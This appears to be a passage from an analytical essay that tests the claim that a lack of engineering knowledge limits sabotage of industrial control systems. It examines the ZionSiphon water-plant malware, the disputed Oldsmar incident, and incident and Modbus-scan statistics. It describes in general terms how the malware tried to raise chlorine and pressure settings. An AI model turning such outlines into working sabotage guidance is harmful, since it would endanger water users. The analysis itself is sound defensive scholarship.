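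Defenders of the claim can answer that it was only about deliberate destruction, so spoiled food and lost pressure are irrelevant. That reply is fair if they limited the claim that way from the start. Assante and Lee wrote about predictable physical destruction in 2015 and expected simple disruption to be far easier. The reply works less well for Help Net Security, which wrote that engineering knowledge "separates a defaced HMI from a capital loss". But the attackers in France cost their victims tens of millions of euros by using a defrost function that the manufacturers had supplied.

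The reply is true by definition, and so unfalsifiable, if "engineered destruction" means destruction that somebody worked out in advance. That definition excludes every ignorant attacker, including one who tried one setting after another until a compressor broke. If the term requires only that the attacker meant to break the machine, he does count, and the reply could turn out to be false.

People who defend the reply can also make it unfalsifiable by explaining away each new case. If attackers break a compressor, defenders of the reply can say that the attackers must have understood it, that the plant's protection must have been faulty, or that the attackers broke it by accident. Any of these may be true, but choosing whichever explanation saves the reply does not test it. To avoid this, they could say in advance which machines they mean, what protection they assume, and what they would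 accept as evidence that the attackers did not understand the machine.

Critics can likewise explain away any lack of destruction by saying that the attackers held back. Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026), in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, argue that a sophisticated tool loses its value once defenders have seen it, so states use the cheapest method that will achieve their aim. They conclude that states almost certainly have greater capabilities than their attacks have revealed. This reasoning is plausible, but it would lead to the same conclusion about a state with nothing in reserve. Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells hardware that restricts traffic into industrial networks, and hidden capabilities would be a reason to buy it.

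### Why a lack of destruction is weak evidence

Attackers rarely destroy machinery, perhaps because they don't know how, or perhaps because they seldom want to. The lack of destruction is stronger evidence that they don't know how if many have tried. As an invented example, suppose that an intruder who tries to break a machine has a 20 per cent chance of success if the necessary knowledge is common, and a 2 per cent chance if it is rare.

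| Intruders who try to break a machine | Chance that all fail if the knowledge is common | Chance that all fail if it is rare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 90% |
| 50 | about 1 in 70,000 | 36% |

If only five intruders have tried to cause destruction, a record without any is compatible with the necessary knowledge being either common or rare, but if fifty have tried, it almost rules out that the knowledge is common. Nobody knows the real number. Many recent attackers seem to have wanted something else, such as publicity, and those at the Polish wind and solar farms probably made no serious attempt to stop generation. Ransomware criminals want money, and the factory shutdowns they cause are mostly a side effect.

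Failed attempts are hard to count because nobody has a reason to investigate when an intruder changes the wrong value and nothing happens. Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, a blog post about the malware of that name, reports that the company's analysts regularly find tools for attacking industrial equipment in public malware collections, and that many of these tools do not work. This suggests that quite a few people try to build such tools but lack something they need. But some of the tools are meant for testing a plant's security, so they are not all failed weapons.

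The successful attacks are not independent of one another. If France is right that a single Iranian unit was behind the attacks on the American water controllers in 2023, the Israeli compressors and the French freezers, these cases show one organisation's progress over three years but not how common its skills are.

The attackers' identity is poor evidence of what their method required. Machtemes, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *2025 OT Cyber Threat Report*, the previous edition of Waterfall's report, attribute five of seven attacks and near misses at North American water utilities in 2024 to Sandworm, which they say posed as the hacktivist group CARR. American agencies describe a looser connection, in which Russian military intelligence supported a group with its own administrators. The intruders who overfilled the tank in Muleshoe only had to change the pump settings, whether they were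 experienced saboteurs of power grids, as Waterfall claims, or hacktivists with a sponsor, as the agencies' account implies.

### ZionSiphon, a failure with several causes

Malware can be more direct evidence of what an attacker knew than the damage is, because its code contains its author's assumptions about the target. ZionSiphon, Kaspersky ICS CERT's main example of clumsiness, is a good case. According to The Hacker News (2026), the first known sample dates from 29 June 2025, five days after a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran ended. The security company Darktrace published its analysis of the malware in April 2026.

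SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities* describes how the program was supposed to work. It checks whether the computer is in Israel and has software and folders typical of a desalination plant. It deletes itself if either check fails; otherwise, it edits configuration files to raise the chlorine dose and the pressure. It then searches the network for industrial devices and tries to make similar changes over Modbus. The program also contains the encoded text "Poisoning the population of Tel Aviv and Haifa".

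The country check never succeeds, even in Israel, because of a coding error. Dragos found that ZionSiphon would not recognise a real desalination plant either, because the program names and folders it looks for are fictional, and probably guesses by a language model. Dragos therefore disagrees with *Inside ZionSiphon* (Paganini, 2026), which described the error as making the malware ineffective "for now", implying that a small correction would make it dangerous.

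The sabotage functions have similar faults. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon*, a post by another industrial security company, reports that the configuration files also seem to be invented, and that real control systems don't typically read their setpoints from such files. The Modbus routine interprets a stored number by its size, but a number in the right range might be a chlorine dose, a pump speed or something irrelevant.

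#### What the author did not know

Most of these faults show that the author lacked product and plant knowledge. The author knew that too much chlorine is harmful and that desalination depends on pressure, but not what software an Israeli desalination plant runs, where it keeps its settings, or which stored number controls the chlorine pump.

In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), DomainTools, which sells threat intelligence, credits the malware with a "structured conceptual model" of water treatment, largely because of the technical terms in its code. These are weak evidence of understanding, since anyone can copy them from a textbook or get them from a chatbot. DomainTools itself suspects that a language model helped write the code.

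The author also seems to have overlooked the physical limits of the equipment. Nozomi Networks points out that utilities size their dosing pumps for normal operation. A pump designed to add 2 parts per million of chlorine to 10 million gallons (38 million litres) of water a day can't add 1,000 parts per million, which would take 38 tonnes of chlorine a day instead of about 76 kilograms. Turning the pump up to its maximum would add only as much extra chlorine as its spare capacity allows. Well-designed plants also have water-quality monitors and hardware interlocks, but some plants lack these protections.

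The case gives the bottleneck claim some support. The evidence of ignorance is in the code itself and doesn't have to be inferred from the failure. Dragos estimates that a working version would require months of research into the specific victim, and probably an intrusion to gather the information. Assante and Lee's model has much the same requirements.

#### Other explanations for the failure

ZionSiphon's author may simply have been a poor programmer. Help Net Security writes that only the routine for spreading by USB stick works, and infers that the author could program but did not know how to sabotage a plant. But Dragos found errors in the USB routine too, and in the routine that deletes the program. If Dragos is right, the author lacked programming skill as well as engineering knowledge, and we can't tell from ZionSiphon which mattered more.

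No one has established that the author wanted the malware to work, either. Nozomi Networks thinks it is a mock-up or a non-functional proof of concept. DomainTools considers several possibilities, including an unfinished prototype, a deliberately restricted version, and a psychological operation meant to frighten Israelis. Someone who only wanted to frighten people would not have needed the correct file names. DomainTools also warns that somebody may have added the anti-Israeli text to incriminate Iran.

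ZionSiphon also had a harder task than most of the intruders who have overfilled tanks or stopped pumps. It had to find and change the right settings by itself, and DomainTools found no channel through which a person could correct it. An intruder at an exposed operator screen may see a labeled chlorine setting and does not need file names. The malware's failure is therefore better evidence about automatic sabotage than about intruders who can see the settings they are changing.

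The companies that analysed ZionSiphon sell security products, so they have an interest in how people see it. Darktrace, for example, benefits if its discovery seems important. SecureWorld's *ZionSiphon* includes the alarming interpretation that malware able to target industrial processes is "no longer exclusive" to the best-equipped attackers. According to Help Net Security, Darktrace also said that an activated ZionSiphon could have done real damage. But SecurityWeek, in its article on Darktrace's findings, judged that the malware's changes were unlikely to affect a real plant.

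Dragos and Nozomi Networks benefit from appearing more sober than other experts. Dragos analyst Jimmy Wylie dismissed the malware as "hype", according to CyberScoop, and in his blog post he recommends the company's annual report on threats it considers more serious. The two companies' criticism is still convincing because they cite specific errors and both found the invented file names.

### Oldsmar, an attack that may not have happened

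On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reportedly watched somebody take control of his computer remotely. According to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023), the first reports described the mouse moving and the setting for sodium hydroxide rising from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. Sodium hydroxide, or lye, makes water less acidic in small doses but is dangerous in large ones. The operator immediately lowered the setting. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2021), city manager Al Braithwaite said alarms would have alerted staff in time even if he had not.

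Officials cited Oldsmar for two years as proof that hackers could poison a town. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the incident came up at almost every congressional hearing on cybersecurity, and that an official mentioned it in 2023 when announcing new rules for water utilities.

By then Braithwaite had left his post, and he told a conference that the incident had been a "non-event". He said the FBI had found no evidence of access from outside and had concluded that the employee credited with catching the change had probably caused it. According to WTSP, a local broadcaster, he also said the employee corrected the setting within two minutes.

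The ABC Action News headline *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* overstates what the FBI said. The FBI said only that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. The sheriff's office said in 2023 that its case was still open.

WaterISAC had suggested early on that the cause might be a typing mistake. Somebody who meant to replace 100 with 111 but forgot to delete the last two zeros would have entered 11100. If they had meant to type 110, the same mistake would have produced 11000, the figure that CyberScoop takes from an Idaho National Laboratory report. The match makes the explanation attractive but doesn't prove that it is correct.

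Neither critics nor defenders of the bottleneck claim should now rely on the Oldsmar incident, because an operator screen shows the same change whether an intruder or an employee made it. While people believed it was an attack, critics could point to a stranger who had reached the chemical controls of a waterworks, and defenders could point to how clumsily he had used them.

People also mistake attacks for accidents. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant blamed a contractor for what CERT Polska later found to be an attack. The incident record may therefore include some accidents and omit some attacks. Doubts about Oldsmar took two years to become widely known, and investigators have had only a few months to examine the water attacks of July 2026.

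### Waterfall's count of physical consequences

The annual report from Waterfall and the incident database ICS STRIVE is one of the few systematic counts. In it, Ginter and colleagues list 57 publicly reported attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024, and attribute most of the decline to a drop in ransomware. States or hacktivists carried out 14 of the 57, twice as many as the year before. Waterfall has a commercial interest in the threat appearing to grow, so the lower total is more credible than its forecast that attacks will increase again in 2026 and 2027.

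Most of the 57 attacks probably never reached a control system. A factory can stop because criminals have encrypted the computers that handle its orders, or because managers shut it down as a precaution. Machtemes and colleagues found that 13 per cent of the 2024 attacks whose pattern they could determine hit operational technology directly. They attribute nearly all direct attacks over the years to states or hacktivists.

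There is no comparable figure for 2025. Ginter and colleagues stopped tracking how attacks affected operations because about 65 per cent of that year's public reports gave too little detail. They write that compromised OT historically accounted for about 30 per cent of attacks, more than twice the share in the previous edition. The two editions use different categories, which may explain the difference. Applying the two percentages to the 57 attacks of 2025 gives a rough estimate of either 7 or 17 direct attacks.

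Not all of the 14 attacks by states and hacktivists were industrial sabotage. In one, a ship ran aground because somebody had jammed its satellite navigation. In another, a 15-year-old in Italy changed the routes of ships, including oil tankers. Neither attacker needed any knowledge of machinery. The 14 also include the opening of a valve at the Norwegian dam.

The count also depends on what Waterfall includes. It left out the attack on Polish wind and solar farms as a "near miss" because the electricity kept flowing, although its criteria include damaged equipment. It generally doesn't cover retail stores, so a future edition might omit the French supermarkets. If included, they could count as one attack despite involving about 700 sites. Counting sites instead of attacks gives a much larger increase between 2023 and 2024, from 412 to 1,015, while Waterfall's number of attacks rose from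 72 to 76.

Ginter and colleagues accept that their total is too low but doubt that many serious attacks stay hidden, because people notice power cuts. They also cite a SANS Institute survey, but it does not support their conclusion. About ten of its 330 respondents, or 3 per cent, reported a security incident that had degraded or stopped an engineering system within a year. Ginter and colleagues call this a small number, yet at that rate 10,000 industrial organisations would have 300 incidents, more than five times Waterfall's total. The true gap could be much smaller, because the survey includes employees' mistakes and minor faults and its respondents may not be typical.

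### Cato's count of reads and writes

Waterfall counts attacks that had an effect, while the network security company Cato Networks has measured something closer to attempts. In *Global Campaign Discovered with Modbus PLCs Targeted and China-Geolocated Infrastructure Observed*, Waizel and Osmani (2026) examined Modbus requests sent from the internet to 14,426 addresses in 70 countries between September and November 2025. About 235,500 requests, from 233 sources, were to read stored values. Only 3,240 were to write new values, all from a single source.

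That is about 73 reads for every write. But one source sent about 158,100 reads to a single target in quick succession, perhaps to overload it. If the total includes these, the ratio without them is about 24 to 1. The number of sources is a better measure of how many people were involved, though one person can use several addresses.

Writing a value over Modbus takes hardly more skill than reading one, so ignorance of the protocol is unlikely to explain why almost nobody tried to write one. Most of the people behind these requests either did not want to change anything or did not know what to change. Some may have been researchers taking an inventory, and others attackers gathering information for later. Cato's figures, at least for people who scan for exposed Modbus devices, don't fit well with the Help Net Security article that cites them, which describes the wish to destroy a plant as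 common. Attackers with a specific target may use other methods, such as the manufacturer's own programming software.

Cato sells a service that blocks such traffic, and the article demonstrates it on a simulated dam. This may be why the title refers to a "global campaign", although the 233 sources may have had nothing to do with one another. The title also mentions China, but the text includes the caveat that a server's location does not identify the person using it.

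Waizel and Osmani could see only the requests, not what they did to the equipment, so the 3,240 writes do not test the bottleneck claim. The writes all began at the same position in the controller's memory and followed the same structure, so they probably came from a script that made no allowance for what each device controlled. If such a script often stopped pumps or spoiled goods, that would be good evidence that attackers can cause harm without understanding the process.
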